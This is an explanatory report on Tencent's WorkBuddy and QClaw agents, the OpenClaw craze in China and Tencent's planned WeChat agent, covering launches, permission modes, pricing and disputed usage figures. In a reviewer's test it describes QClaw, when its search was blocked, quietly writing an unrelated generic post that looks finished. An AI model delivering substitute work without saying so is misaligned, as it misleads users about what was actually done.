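# Tencent's QClaw and WorkBuddy agents and its plan for an agent in WeChat

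## What Tencent released and what it was reported to be planning

Tencent is the Chinese technology company that owns WeChat, an app that more than a billion people, most of them in China, use for messages, payments and everyday services. In March 2026 Tencent released WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work, and began testing QClaw, an agent that works on a user's computer and takes instructions through WeChat. On 10 March the technology news site The Information reported that Tencent was also building an agent inside WeChat that would hail rides and order food. That project became Xiaowei, an assistant that Tencent has been testing with a selected share of users since June 2026.

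QClaw, WorkBuddy and the agent reportedly planned for WeChat had reached different stages and did different work, though much of the coverage treated them as one launch.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools. A chatbot only answers in text, so someone who asks one how to total last month's invoices gets instructions and then has to do the work themselves.

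Suppose a user wants to put the totals of February's invoices into a spreadsheet and email it to an accountant. The agent program sends the model this request and a list of available tools: a file search, a spreadsheet editor and an email account. The model returns a call to search the documents folder for invoices dated February. The program runs the search, which finds eleven files, and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The model then returns a call to open the first file, and the program opens it and sends back the contents. This repeats until the model returns a message that the job is finished, or until the program stops to get the user's permission, perhaps before sending the email.

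The model produces only text. The agent's abilities depend on the tools that the surrounding program connects and the permissions that the user grants. An agent with access to a folder can rename the files in it, but it cannot order a taxi without a connection to a taxi service and a means of payment. Mistakes also carry forward, so an agent that searches the wrong folder at the start ends up emailing the accountant the wrong totals.

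WorkBuddy supports two common ways for developers to extend agents, skills and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A skill is a package of instructions and code for one kind of task, such as turning a folder of receipts into an expense claim. MCP is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, so the maker of a calendar or a database can write one connection for many agents.

### OpenClaw and the lobster

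The excitement of early 2026 was about OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. Gordon (2026) explains in *Raise a lobster* that it contains no language model of its own. The user picks a model from an AI company, and OpenClaw adds instructions for breaking a goal into subtasks, connections to tools, and a memory of what the agent has done. It runs on the user's own computer or a rented server. The user commands it by messaging it in a chat app, so a person on a train can text an instruction to a laptop at home.

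Steinberger's January announcement on the OpenClaw site listed WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Slack and Teams as places to do this. It did not include WeChat, which left an obvious opportunity for Tencent.

The project started in late 2025 as a weekend experiment called WhatsApp Relay. Steinberger soon renamed it Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, and changed the name again when Anthropic's lawyers asked him to. It was called Moltbot for a few days at the end of January, then OpenClaw. Its mascot was a lobster throughout, and Chinese users came to call the software "the lobster" and setting up a copy "raising a lobster". By late March it had 2 million active users, according to The Next Web (2026), and the security company SecurityScorecard estimated that activity in China was roughly double that in the United States.

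Curiosity explains some of this, but so do substantial financial incentives. OpenClaw was awkward to install, so technicians quickly began charging 500 yuan (about $72) for a home visit to set it up, and charged again to remove it for people who changed their minds. Some local authorities also offered subsidies. Gordon reports that Shenzhen's Longgang district promised up to 10 million yuan each to "one-person companies", firms whose founder is the only shareholder. Shenzhen Government Online described service zones there where people could have OpenClaw set up for free.

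Cloud companies had the clearest commercial reason to promote agents, because they sell both the language model calls an agent makes at each step and the always-on machines it needs to work overnight. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Offer Free OpenClaw Installations to Boost Cloud Services* (2026) described the free installations by Tencent, ByteDance and others as a way to win cloud customers.

Tencent held its own event outside its headquarters on Friday 6 March. Zhong Yucheng, director of Tencent's lightweight cloud business, described how it came about in an interview in Cheng's *Tencent gets bolder with agentic AI as OpenClaw sparks hype and competition*. On 1 March the cloud unit offered staff several hundred free trial vouchers for OpenClaw, and they claimed them all in under 20 seconds. Colleagues then wanted help installing it. The team planned an outdoor session for employees, opened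 it to the public after others suggested it, and posted a teaser video that spread much further than expected.

Nearly 1,000 people queued. The organisers had allowed five minutes for each person but needed 20 to 30. They completed more than 500 installations, and Zhong said about 80% of participants had no technical background. Gordon describes people having the software installed on their laptops, but Chen writes in *Tencent launches WorkBuddy AI agent as OpenClaw craze spreads* that the engineers used Lighthouse, Tencent's rented cloud servers. Zhong's account fits Chen's better, since Zhong said the session was held because OpenClaw is harder to set up in the cloud than at home.

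A queue for free installation is weak evidence of how many people kept using OpenClaw. Zhong did not consider OpenClaw a breakthrough on the level of ChatGPT, and said that earlier tools could already do much of the same in 2025, though they were harder to start using. In the same month, Lu reported in *Tencent unveils five OpenClaw agents in race to control AI interfaces* that users were discovering that it cost from tens of yuan to hundreds of dollars a month to run.

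### Tencent's position before March

Tencent started with a very popular app and a weak chatbot. WeChat, called Weixin in mainland China, had 1.418 billion monthly users across both versions at the end of 2025, according to Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). That number had risen to 1.439 billion by June 2026.

Much of what people do in WeChat besides chatting happens in mini programs, small apps that run inside WeChat and need no separate installation. A taxi company, restaurant chain or shop can have its own. More than 900 million people use mini programs every day for services such as food delivery and ride-hailing, according to the newsletter writer crossingriver in *4 Million Mini-Programs, One AI Agent*. They can pay with WeChat Pay, the app's payment service. Tencent also runs WeCom, a workplace messaging app that connects to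 WeChat, so a shop assistant using WeCom can message a customer on WeChat.

Tencent had a reputation for caution in AI, and its spending partly supports this. In March 2025 it planned to spend a low-teens percentage of that year's revenue on capital expenditure, including AI infrastructure (Fortune, 2025). Caixin's *As AI Agents Take Off, Tencent Sees Its Edge* (2026) puts the actual figure at 79 billion yuan, about 10.5% of revenue and less than Tencent's rivals spent. American limits on chip exports also contributed, according to Caixin, and Tencent's managers told investors that a shortage of AI chips had held back its cloud sales.

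Tencent spent 18 billion yuan in 2025 on its two biggest new AI products, the Hunyuan family of language models and the Yuanbao chatbot app. It expected to more than double its spending on new AI products in 2026.

Yuanbao was far behind Doubao, the chatbot of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Gordon cites figures from The Information of 109 million users for Yuanbao and 315 million for Doubao. How Yuanbao compares with Qwen, Alibaba's assistant app, is less clear, because the companies spent heavily on giveaways around the Lunar New Year in February 2026 and the trackers disagree about the effect. Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* cites a survey in which Yuanbao peaked at 50 million daily users and Qwen at 30 million. But the research firm QuestMobile counted 73.5 million people on Qwen on 7 February alone, according to Michigan Public (2026).

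Yuanbao's audience then fell the most of the three in the Reuters survey, and QuestMobile found that it had largely returned to its level before the promotion, according to Cheng's *WeChat explores building in-house AI model as Tencent ramps up AI push*. By May, QuestMobile's top tier consisted of Doubao with 382 million monthly users, Qwen with 167 million and the start-up DeepSeek with 130 million, as TechNode's *China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026) reported.

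Tencent's chatbot mattered less in the competition over agents. The company's ambition to put an agent in WeChat was public well before March. In late 2025, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that WeChat would eventually have an agent, which could draw on the app's social network, mini programs, shops and payment system.

### 6 to 22 March 2026

- 6 March: Tencent holds the free OpenClaw installation event in Shenzhen. WorkBuddy and QClaw are still internal products.
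- 7 March: QQ, Tencent's older messaging app, adds a quick way to connect an OpenClaw agent, by the chronology in Caixin's *Tencent Moves to Bring OpenClaw AI Assistant Into WeChat* (2026).
- 8 or 9 March: WeCom does the same. Caixin gives the later date; CnTechPost's *Tencent expands desktop AI lineup with QClaw following WorkBuddy debut* (2026) gives the earlier one.
- 9 March: Tencent launches WorkBuddy to the public.
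- 10 March: Tencent announces that QClaw is in internal testing. On the same day The Information publishes its report on a "top-secret" WeChat agent, citing four people familiar with the project.
- 11 March: Pony Ma, Tencent's chief executive, writes in a social media post that the company now has a range of "lobsters", among them local, cloud and enterprise versions.
- 18 March: Tencent publishes its 2025 results. On the call with investors Lau says that Tencent is building agents to act for users inside WeChat, especially in mini programs.
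- 20 March: Tencent opens QClaw to public testing. Until then users had needed an invitation code, as CnTechPost's *Tencent opens QClaw to public testing amid fierce AI rivalry* (2026) reported.
- 22 March: Tencent launches ClawBot, a contact in WeChat through which users can command their own OpenClaw agent.

Tencent confirmed the WeChat project on the call on 18 March. For the previous eight days, the story had rested on unnamed sources, and Tencent had made no public comment. The timetable still came from The Information's sources, who had warned that it could slip. It called for a limited test around the middle of the year and a release to everyone in the third quarter.

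### What had launched, what was in testing and what was a plan

| | On 10 March | On 22 March | Work it was meant to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | Launched the day before | Available | Office tasks on a computer, such as data analysis and handling files |
| QClaw | Internal test | Public test | Tasks on a computer, on orders sent from a phone through WeChat |
| ClawBot | Not yet out | Launched | Carrying messages between a WeChat user and that user's OpenClaw agent |
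| WeChat agent | A press report | In development, by Tencent's own account | Rides, food orders and other services through mini programs |

CnTechPost's *Tencent reportedly plans WeChat AI agent to automate daily tasks* (11 March 2026) gives rides and restaurant orders as examples of what the reported WeChat agent would handle. It lists WorkBuddy and QClaw separately, with the status of each.

Other accounts could mislead readers. *Tencent logs 16pc jump in annual net profit* (2026), an AFP story carried by RTHK, described agents as tools that carry out real-life tasks such as sending emails or booking flights, and named WorkBuddy in the same sentence. That is a fair definition of agents in general, but a reader could easily conclude that WorkBuddy had been released as a tool for booking travel. QClaw runs on a computer and uses the phone as a remote control, but Global Voices' *China catches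 ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) described it as a one-click installation for mobile devices.

Nearly all of these products involve WeChat, which added to the confusion. With QClaw, the user sends orders through WeChat to a computer, where the agent works on files and programs. The planned agent was to work inside WeChat, operating the mini programs of taxi firms and restaurants. Lu reports that QClaw came from a different part of the company than the planned agent did, the team behind Tencent's PC Manager software, which built it in about two weeks. Some observers nevertheless took QClaw for a first step towards the planned agent.

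Lu counted QClaw among five tools that Tencent had launched, and the Reuters reporters Mo and Woo included it in the suite that the company had launched earlier in March. Anyone could download QClaw by the time Mo and Woo wrote on 22 March, so "launched" was more imprecise than wrong, though it would have been wrong on 10 March.

Computer tasks and errands can overlap. Gordon mentions making reservations among the things people ask OpenClaw agents to do, and since Tencent built QClaw on OpenClaw, a determined user might get it to book a table through a website. That is still quite different from an agent with a direct connection to the services inside WeChat. Caixin's *WeChat Opens AI Agent Ecosystem for Food Orders and Flight Bookings* (2026) reported that Tencent did not let outside developers connect their services to WeChat's AI system until 8 June 2026. That was three months after the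 headlines about rides and takeaways.

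## WorkBuddy, the agent for office work

WorkBuddy grew out of CodeBuddy, Tencent Cloud's agent for programmers. Wang Shengjie, WorkBuddy's first product manager, had worked on CodeBuddy for three years and found that people who did not write software struggled to use it. He thought that making a complicated slide deck was about as hard as writing code, so CodeBuddy's technology should be able to do both. After the American company Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office tasks, in early January 2026, Wang and a few colleagues quickly built a prototype. They released version 0.01 inside Tencent on 17 January, as Wang recalled in 钛媒体's *WorkBuddy这一年*, a retrospective on the product.

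Many people later took WorkBuddy for a copy of OpenClaw. Wang insists that it contains none of OpenClaw's code, and Tencent's dates support him at least on the order of events. Chen reports that the internal test began on 6 February, a month before people queued for OpenClaw in Shenzhen. But WorkBuddy can use skills written for OpenClaw, and Tencent launched it three days after the queue, so it very likely benefited from the OpenClaw craze.

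The team built WorkBuddy for colleagues outside software development, who needed help with slides, data and reports. More than 2,000 employees had tried it by the launch, according to Chen. 钛媒体 reports that the number passed 2,000 on the second day, so it is unclear whether WorkBuddy caught on quickly or reached that number over several weeks of testing.

### The launch on 9 March

WorkBuddy avoided most of the difficulty of installing OpenClaw. TechNode reported that users downloaded a desktop program and typed what they wanted, without setting up a cloud server. WorkBuddy supported more than 20 skill packages for jobs such as finding information and drafting reports, and could connect to other tools through MCP.

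Users could choose between Tencent's Hunyuan models and four model families from other Chinese companies: DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said in 钛媒体's retrospective that an automatic mode sends simple tasks to cheaper models and harder ones to stronger models.

People could also send WorkBuddy instructions from a phone. Tencent said that connecting it to WeCom took as little as a minute (Shenzhen Daily, *Tencent launches OpenClaw-compatible AI agent 'WorkBuddy'*, 2026). It also worked with QQ, ByteDance's Feishu and Alibaba's DingTalk, so an office that relied on a competitor's messaging app could still use Tencent's agent. Wang gave the example of someone who realises at home that they forgot to copy a file to iCloud. They can message WorkBuddy, which copies the file on the office computer.

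On the first day, many users had trouble logging in and the service was unstable. The surge in traffic also disrupted CodeBuddy, which shares WorkBuddy's accounts and underlying architecture. According to the news items collected in DoNews' *WorkBuddy*, Tencent apologised on 10 March and announced that it had expanded capacity tenfold and restored the service. Tencent had clearly underestimated demand, but the number of users can't be worked out from the tenfold increase because the starting capacity is unstated.

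The episode also shows that "local" software of this kind still depends on a server. WorkBuddy runs on the user's computer, but it needs a model on a server to determine its next step.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a regional sales manager has twelve spreadsheets, one from each branch, and wants WorkBuddy to turn them into a five-page quarterly report with charts. Tencent's user guides and privacy policy let us infer what would happen at each stage.

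The manager first creates a folder for the task and puts the spreadsheets in it. WorkBuddy treats this folder as the task's workspace and mainly reads and saves files there. Tencent's *Permission Modes*, a guide to what the agent may do without asking, recommends using copies of important files because WorkBuddy's protections do not replace backups.

The manager then types the request. WorkBuddy sends it to a language model in the cloud, which returns a first step, probably to open the spreadsheets and see how each branch has laid out its figures. The program on the computer opens them, and WorkBuddy sends the relevant contents to the model, which can only use figures it receives. Under the privacy policy for the international edition, Tencent passes users' instructions and files to language models run by other companies. Tencent stores copies of users' submissions and the responses on its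 servers for up to 14 days. The desktop program's settings stay on the computer.

So most of the work happens on the manager's machine, but the sales figures leave it. A company with confidential figures needs to consider this before anyone starts the task.

Next, the model may write a short script to combine the twelve spreadsheets. Tencent lists running scripts among the operations that usually need the user's approval. However, WorkBuddy first runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can access. If the sandbox blocks a command, WorkBuddy may ask the user for approval, depending on the risk. A script that only adds up columns may therefore run without the user being asked.

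WorkBuddy can also save the finished report in the workspace without asking. It backs up existing files before changing them, but only on Windows. It should stop for approval before deleting many files at once or writing to a location that holds passwords or security settings. If the manager clicks "cancel", WorkBuddy skips that step, and the manager can ask for a safer method, such as listing the files before deleting any.

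A second mode, Full Access, turns these prompts off. Tencent recommends it only for short periods, on trusted tasks in isolated folders or on test machines, and advises against using it with customer or financial data. The manager should therefore leave the prompts on for the sales report.

The prompts protect the computer but do little to make the report accurate. For example, no prompt appears when the agent counts cancelled orders as sales. 雷峰网's *腾讯的 Agent 布局，不止 WorkBuddy* describes such a mistake in a demonstration by Amazon's cloud business and the software company dbt Labs, which did not involve WorkBuddy. Their agent overstated revenue of $11.36 million by $3.5 million because it ignored discounts and refunds and included cancelled orders and test accounts.

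Tencent has found the same weakness in its own tests. Its agents correctly answered 83.5% of questions about company data, and 95.9% when they used a separate product that defines business terms. About one answer in 25 was still wrong with that product, so the manager still has to check the totals.

Wang accepts that people will remain involved. He places OpenClaw at the fully automatic end of a scale and WorkBuddy about halfway along it. He thinks OpenClaw went further than most users currently need.

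### Credits and prices

WorkBuddy charges in credits, and a task has no fixed price. According to Tencent's *Credits*, a request costs more if it uses a premium model, involves a more complex task or is part of a longer conversation. The sales report would cost more than a simple question because the model has to read twelve spreadsheets and keep track of their contents through the later steps.

These are the prices on the international site, from Tencent's *Pricing*. They took effect on 7 August 2026.

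| Plan | Price | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Nothing | 100 a month |
| Pro | $10 a month | 2,000 a month |
| Team | $40 per person a month | 1,000 per person a month, in a shared pool |
| Pro top-up | $15, paid once | 500, valid for a month |

Extra credits are expensive for individuals. A Pro subscriber pays 3 cents for each top-up credit, six times the half cent paid for each credit in the plan. Unused monthly credits expire.

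For a limited time, Tencent has also given free users 30 credits for each day they start a conversation or task in the desktop program. Someone who did this every day for a month would collect 900 credits, nine times the normal free allowance. The offer gives people a reason to use the agent daily, even when they have no work for it. Tencent's *Subscription Policy* limits the offer to the international site, so it probably explains little of WorkBuddy's popularity in China.

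### From a desktop program to a workplace platform

On 2 April, within a month of WorkBuddy's launch, Tencent's cloud business created a department for WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy. In July the department also absorbed the team behind QClaw. At the end of April Tencent connected WorkBuddy to its online document service, so that the agent could read files and save its work there.

The enterprise edition followed on 5 June. Liu Yi, the Tencent Cloud vice president in charge of WorkBuddy, argued that agents had made individuals far more productive while companies still had trouble sharing the benefits. One person might work out an excellent way to prepare a contract, for example, and nobody else in the office would have it. 李 (2026), in *“上岸”的Agent*, describes three main additions:

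- "Digital employees" are agents that run in the cloud around the clock and connect to a company's documents and business systems.
- Projects are shared spaces in which several people and agents can work with the same files and skills.
- An administration console lets managers set permissions and monitor usage.

On 16 June, Tencent announced a version of WorkBuddy for government offices in Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen. It planned to make this version available to all of the province's civil servants.

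In June, WorkBuddy also gained a payment card that let it order from the delivery company Meituan. WorkBuddy had a phone app by 9 June, the date of a help page that explains how to change the app's settings. In July, Tencent presented WorkBuddy's apps for three platforms at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

By August, WorkBuddy had reportedly become one of Tencent's highest priorities. TechNode's *Tencent reportedly makes WorkBuddy a top strategic AI priority* (2026) cites a report in the Chinese newspaper IT Times that Tencent was giving the product more computing power, staff and advertising, including outdoor posters in Beijing and Shenzhen. Unnamed sources familiar with Tencent's cloud division told the newspaper that the company was internally treating WorkBuddy as a potential product on the scale of QQ and WeChat. Tencent's later product releases are consistent with WorkBuddy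 being a priority, but the comparison with WeChat describes an ambition and comes only from those sources.

On 2 September Tencent opened WorkBuddy to outside companies, which can now build the agent into their own products. TechNode's *Tencent opens WorkBuddy to third-party developers with 100+ partners* (2026) reported that more than 100 partners had joined, including over 30 software providers. Tencent also showed nine devices made with partners, such as smart glasses that record sound and images, which WorkBuddy turns into meeting minutes.

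Yicai Global's *Tencent Launches WorkBuddy Open Platform With Access to Underlying Agent Capabilities* reports that an executive at one of the hardware partners said the company was considering adding other agents as well.

The biggest practical change for office workers probably came on 14 October, when Tencent put WorkBuddy inside WeCom. Until then, employees often had to collect the material for a task themselves and give it to the agent. With a company's permission, WorkBuddy can now read the messages, documents and meeting records in WeCom.

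Zhang (2026), in *企业微信和 WorkBuddy 组了个「王炸局」，AI 终于不用人伺候了*, tried WorkBuddy in WeCom with early access. Using AI to write monthly reports had already saved the editorial team about 20 minutes, but gathering the articles and traffic figures for the AI could take 15. In WeCom, Zhang could ask for the report in one sentence and let WorkBuddy find the material. These are rough figures from one office, but they show why access to files and conversations can matter as much as the quality of the model.

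Zhang also asked WorkBuddy to set up a group chat. It found the right colleagues, and WeCom then showed the chat's name and three members for approval before creating the group.

This deeper access makes mistakes harder to trace, because one task can involve many calls to models and tools. The day before the WeCom release, Tencent gave administrators of the enterprise edition a way to follow each task step by step, see what it cost and find where it failed. 钛媒体's *看懂 WorkBuddy 打通企微，上下文只是前菜* points out that these records do not replace access controls or human approval for payments and important decisions.

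On 29 October Tencent added a live view of the computer to WorkBuddy's phone app. Agents often stop because an account has logged out or a permission has expired, and the user can now fix this from the phone. The computer must stay on, with WorkBuddy running. Wu (2026), in *Tencent's WorkBuddy adds remote control*, doubts that a phone will work as well for complicated jobs that need several windows. The remote view uses no credits.

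Tencent released Hy4, a new version of its Hunyuan model, on 4 November and offered it first in WorkBuddy. Many users reached their usage limits on the first day, and Tencent again expanded capacity tenfold, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026).

### The claim to lead the market

钛媒体 reports that WorkBuddy had 20.97 million visits in June 2026, more than the second and third products combined. This count, which it attributes to the Chinese research firm Analysys, is the best-known evidence that WorkBuddy leads its market. Sinolytics' *Weekly Facts & Figures* puts the market's total at 60.6 million visits, which gives WorkBuddy a share of about 35%. Products from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance together received about 93% of the visits.

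DoNews and Yicai Global cite the June figure as well, but they are repeating one count, so their agreement does not confirm it.

The figure counts visits to programs on personal computers and leaves out phones. One person who opens WorkBuddy twice a day can account for about 60 visits a month. The figure also depends on which products the researchers included. Yicai Global lists a ByteDance product it calls "TradeIDE" in second place. This is presumably Trae, a tool for programmers, in which case the ranking was not limited to office work.

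The June ranking also came before two rival products. Alibaba began testing QwenWork, which combines three of its agents, at the end of July, and ByteDance launched Doubao Work in late August. The ranking is good evidence that WorkBuddy was ahead before its main competitors released these products, but weak evidence about its position at the end of the year.

Tencent's claims have changed over time. DoNews summarised the company's results in May as showing that WorkBuddy had the most daily users in China. 李 quotes Pony Ma as more cautiously calling it "one of" the most widely used AI productivity agents in the country, and Tencent Cloud used a similar phrase in June. The cautious version is more reliable because it comes directly from the company.

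Tencent finally gave a user count for WorkBuddy in November, and *马化腾称WorkBuddy是国内最大AI应用 腾讯市值却创今年新低* (乐天, 2026) reports that it was more than 10 million daily users at the start of that month. This is hard to reconcile with the June count unless usage grew enormously. The 20.97 million visits in that month work out at about 700,000 a day, so WorkBuddy had at most about 700,000 daily users on computers, if each of them made at least one visit. Some of the gap may come from use on phones and in WeCom, and some from differences in counting. Tencent also advertised heavily between June and November.

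Ma also said on the same occasion that Tencent believed WorkBuddy had become China's largest AI application, measured by the tokens its users consume each day. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that language models read and write. Doubao is far larger by number of users.

WorkBuddy used more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 10 million for each daily user. That is as much text as dozens of long novels, and hardly anyone needs that much written. Agents use so many tokens because the model typically receives the instructions and earlier results again at every step, so a task with fifty steps can use the same opening text fifty times. An agent also uses more tokens when it makes a mistake and tries again.

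Tencent's managers told investors that WorkBuddy earns money from the tokens people use, unlike ordinary software subscriptions, according to 东方财富网's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线？* (2026). IT168 reports that Tencent's cloud revenue rose 35% from a year earlier in the third quarter, and Ma named WorkBuddy and renting out more computing power among the causes.

Visits and tokens don't measure how much useful work people got done. Wang says users most often ask for slides and in-depth research, but a count of requests doesn't measure how many of the slides anyone presented or how long people spent correcting them. The closest measurement comes from Tencent Cloud, which reported in June that a new Hunyuan model had cut the average time to complete a task in WorkBuddy by 47%. That figure covers only the agent's time and excludes the time users then spend checking its work.

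## QClaw, the agent commanded from WeChat

QClaw is Tencent's version of OpenClaw for people who would struggle to install OpenClaw themselves. Tencent opened it to the public on 20 March 2026, eleven days after launching WorkBuddy, and announced on 24 September that it would shut QClaw down on 24 December. As of early December, only existing users can use it.

### What QClaw adds to OpenClaw

The agent inside QClaw is OpenClaw. Tencent added a one-click installer, a set of Chinese language models and a connection to WeChat and QQ. It did not rewrite OpenClaw itself, according to a report by the Chinese outlet Z Finance, summarised in CnTechPost's *Tencent tests QClaw to ride global OpenClaw wave*.

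Each addition saves the user some work. Installing OpenClaw normally involves typing commands and setting up other software it depends on. QClaw's users download a Windows or Mac program that does this in the background. To connect OpenClaw to a model, users usually open an account with an AI company and copy an access key into the settings. QClaw came with a default model and a free daily allowance, so beginners could skip this step. Users could still enter their own key for another model.

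QClaw users gained more choice of models and agents over the spring. Towson reports in *Tencent's AI Agent Surge* that they could switch between DeepSeek-V4 and a preview of Tencent's own Hy3 model, and could run Hermes Agent, an open-source rival to OpenClaw, in the same program. Towson is a consultant who discloses recent work for Tencent, but these are simple facts about the product.

Lu found in March that QClaw was attracting more attention than any of Tencent's other new agent tools. This is probably because QClaw connects to WeChat, which was not on OpenClaw's list of supported chat apps in January. CnTechPost reported that QClaw also worked with WeCom, Feishu and DingTalk by its public release.

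### From the phone to the computer and back

Someone at work who needs a price list from their home computer can open QClaw in WeChat on their phone and ask it to find and send the latest version.

The phone only sends the request and shows the result. WeChat carries the message to the QClaw program on the home computer. As with any agent, a language model on its provider's servers chooses each step, and the home computer carries it out. Once the computer has the right file, it sends the file back through WeChat.

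QClaw can only use what the user allows. According to QClaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a help page for the international version, the user must grant each permission, such as reading email or a calendar, in the computer's own settings and can withdraw it at any time.

QClaw, like WorkBuddy, is only partly "local". The computer handles the files and carries out the actions, but requests to the model go to the model's provider, according to Tencent's account in Lin's *Tencent opens international beta for AI agent product QClaw*. The model may need only file names to find a price list, but it has to receive the text of a contract to summarise it. Tencent's (2026) statement, in its announcement of the international version, that QClaw processes all data "within the user environment" is therefore too strong.

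The user can still send a message from WeChat when the home computer is off or asleep, but QClaw can't act on it because it runs on that computer. The *Frequently Asked Questions* advertise that QClaw can work in the background while its owner sleeps, which requires the computer to stay awake. The release notes of 21 April (QClaw, 2026) include a new "Keep Awake" mode, presumably for this reason.

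WorkBuddy had a partial solution. Towson describes a cloud mode in WorkBuddy's WeChat mini program that runs tasks on a server, so the user's computer can be off. But the agent then can't fetch a price list stored only on that computer.

### How Tencent made it

The idea came from Zhang Shuyu, a product manager who joined Tencent in September 2025. The Information reports that she became obsessed with OpenClaw soon after it took off in January and quickly thought of a version that people could install with one click and control from WeChat. She told Lu, whose article gives her name as Shu Yu, that the product met a need inside Tencent during the OpenClaw boom.

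Her colleagues on the PC Manager team make a utility program that, by Lin's account, hundreds of millions of people in China use on their computers, so they had experience with software that has deep access to a user's machine. The team is part of Tencent's Cloud and Smart Industries Group, which also makes WorkBuddy, and is separate from the WeChat team. It could reach WeChat's users without building anything like the agent Tencent was planning for WeChat.

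Two weeks is a plausible time for this work because the hardest part already existed in OpenClaw. *QClaw 停运* (奇点湃, 2026), a commentary on QClaw's closure, adds that the team had five people and began without a budget or formal approval. That may well be right, but the commentary gets other facts wrong. It dates the queue outside Tencent's headquarters to 9 March and says it was for QClaw, when people had queued for OpenClaw on 6 March.

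The date testing began is slightly uncertain. Tencent Cloud announced the internal test on 10 March, and CnTechPost's *Tencent develops standalone QClaw app to expand AI agent ecosystem* (2026) gives that as the first day. But Z Finance had reported on 8 March that the test was already under way. Tencent had most likely been testing QClaw on a small scale for at least a few days before the announcement.

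The public version of 20 March let users schedule recurring tasks and, in WeCom, have QClaw summarise group chats and draft replies.

Tencent released an international version of QClaw as a free beta on 21 April. It had 20,000 places for users in Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, who could send instructions through WhatsApp or Telegram. Tencent planned to add more countries gradually.

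According to TechNode (2026), Tencent said that it had built the international version in five days and that QClaw had written 99% of the code. The team was adapting an existing program, and the 99% figure doesn't measure how much work people did in deciding what to build and checking the results. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, who had since moved to OpenAI, endorsed the release on X and said that Tencent had contributed fixes and updates to OpenClaw.

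### The update of 18 March and a hands-on test

Two days before the public release, Tencent moved QClaw's entry point in WeChat to a mini program. Users could now send files to and from the computer without leaving WeChat. The update also added a page of ready-made tasks and let more people into the test.

The mini program was still a remote control for a computer, not the agent that Tencent was planning for WeChat.

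Sun (2026) tried the new version for *Tencent QClaw*, a review that TMTPost (钛媒体) published on the day of the update. Sun first used WeChat to tell QClaw to delete all the screenshots on the computer's desktop. Once QClaw had permission to use the computer's storage, it deleted 12 old screenshots in about 10 seconds and left the other images alone.

QClaw also did well when Sun asked it to make a skill for monitoring the news. It produced one that drew on several sources and wrote its results in Chinese.

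Two other tasks failed. Sun asked for a post announcing the QClaw update, based on the conversation so far. When something blocked its search for information, QClaw ignored the conversation and wrote a general explainer about itself from public information. Sun then asked it to switch to a better-looking profile picture in a cyberpunk style. QClaw returned a text prompt for Midjourney, a separate image generator, instead of changing the picture.

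Four tasks by one reviewer can't establish how often QClaw succeeds, but in these tests it succeeded when everything it needed was at hand and failed when a search was unavailable or the job called for an image. The failed post is more worrying than the failed image, because anyone can see that a prompt is not a picture, while a post on the wrong subject looks finished until somebody reads it. In a task like the first one, ten seconds also leaves a user on a phone little time to stop a wrong deletion.

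According to Sun's figures, the default model came with 40 million free tokens a day. A simple exchange used about 18,000 tokens and a scheduling task about 180,000, so the allowance covered more than 200 scheduling tasks. Sun puts the price of mainstream models at 8 yuan per million tokens. At that price, each scheduling task would cost about 1.4 yuan and the full daily allowance would be worth 320 yuan. Few people would have used all of it, and Tencent's own costs were probably below the market price. Still, each active user cost Tencent much more than an extra user of an ordinary messaging app would.

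### How many people used QClaw

The published figures disagree.

| Source | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, as Lin and TechNode report it | More than 1 million users | First ten days |
| Press reports that Leiphone cites | Several million users | First week |
| QuestMobile, as 奇点湃 cites it | 2.259 million monthly users | Month not given |

Tencent's own figure is the most reliable for the early days. Leiphone's *独家丨腾讯整合Workbuddy与QClaw团队* attributes the claim of several million users only to unnamed media. Tencent was promoting QClaw abroad in April and would surely have used that number if QClaw had gained several million users in a week. Even within a single news item, *消息称腾讯整合Workbuddy与QClaw团队* (杨, 2026), the figures are inconsistent, with more than a million users after a week in the summary but several million in the text.

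It is also unclear whether Tencent's ten days began with the internal test or the public release. A million users would be remarkable for the internal test, when people still needed invitation codes.

QuestMobile's count is more useful because it covers people who used QClaw during a month, not everyone who ever signed up. If it is right, QClaw kept a respectable audience after the first rush, though only about one person for every 600 WeChat users. 奇点湃 compares this count with 20 million monthly users for WorkBuddy, but that number looks like a misreading of WorkBuddy's 20.97 million visits in June. 奇点湃 therefore probably overstates the gap between the two products.

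### From a separate product to a closing one

Zhang left Tencent on 29 June after about ten months. She announced her departure on social media on 2 July and wrote that she had reached her goals for this stage early, according to TMTPost's *腾讯QClaw负责人宣布离职，并否认内部赛马*. She did not name a new employer.

On 20 July, Tencent announced internally that it was moving QClaw's business and part of its team to Cloud Product Department 6, which makes WorkBuddy. It said QClaw would continue to operate.

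About nine weeks later Tencent announced the closure. Its timetable has three dates:

- On 24 September 2026 Tencent stopped accepting new users and selling or renewing subscriptions.
- At midnight at the start of 24 December 2026 QClaw stops working, apart from the tools for backing up data and moving it to WorkBuddy.
- On 24 March 2027 those tools close too. Tencent will then delete users' data, except where the law requires it to keep them, as TechNode's *Tencent’s QClaw to stop operating on December 24* (2026) reported.

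Users can apply for refunds on unexpired subscriptions and unused credits, according to *騰訊AI「小龍蝦」半年就收攤！QClaw宣布12月24日全面停運* (曾, 2026). They can download their settings, chat records, the agent's memories and the personality they gave it, or transfer all of these to WorkBuddy. Tencent gives users who move 1,000 WorkBuddy credits, and up to 5,000 more if they then buy their first WorkBuddy membership. It is unclear whether the same timetable applies to the international beta.

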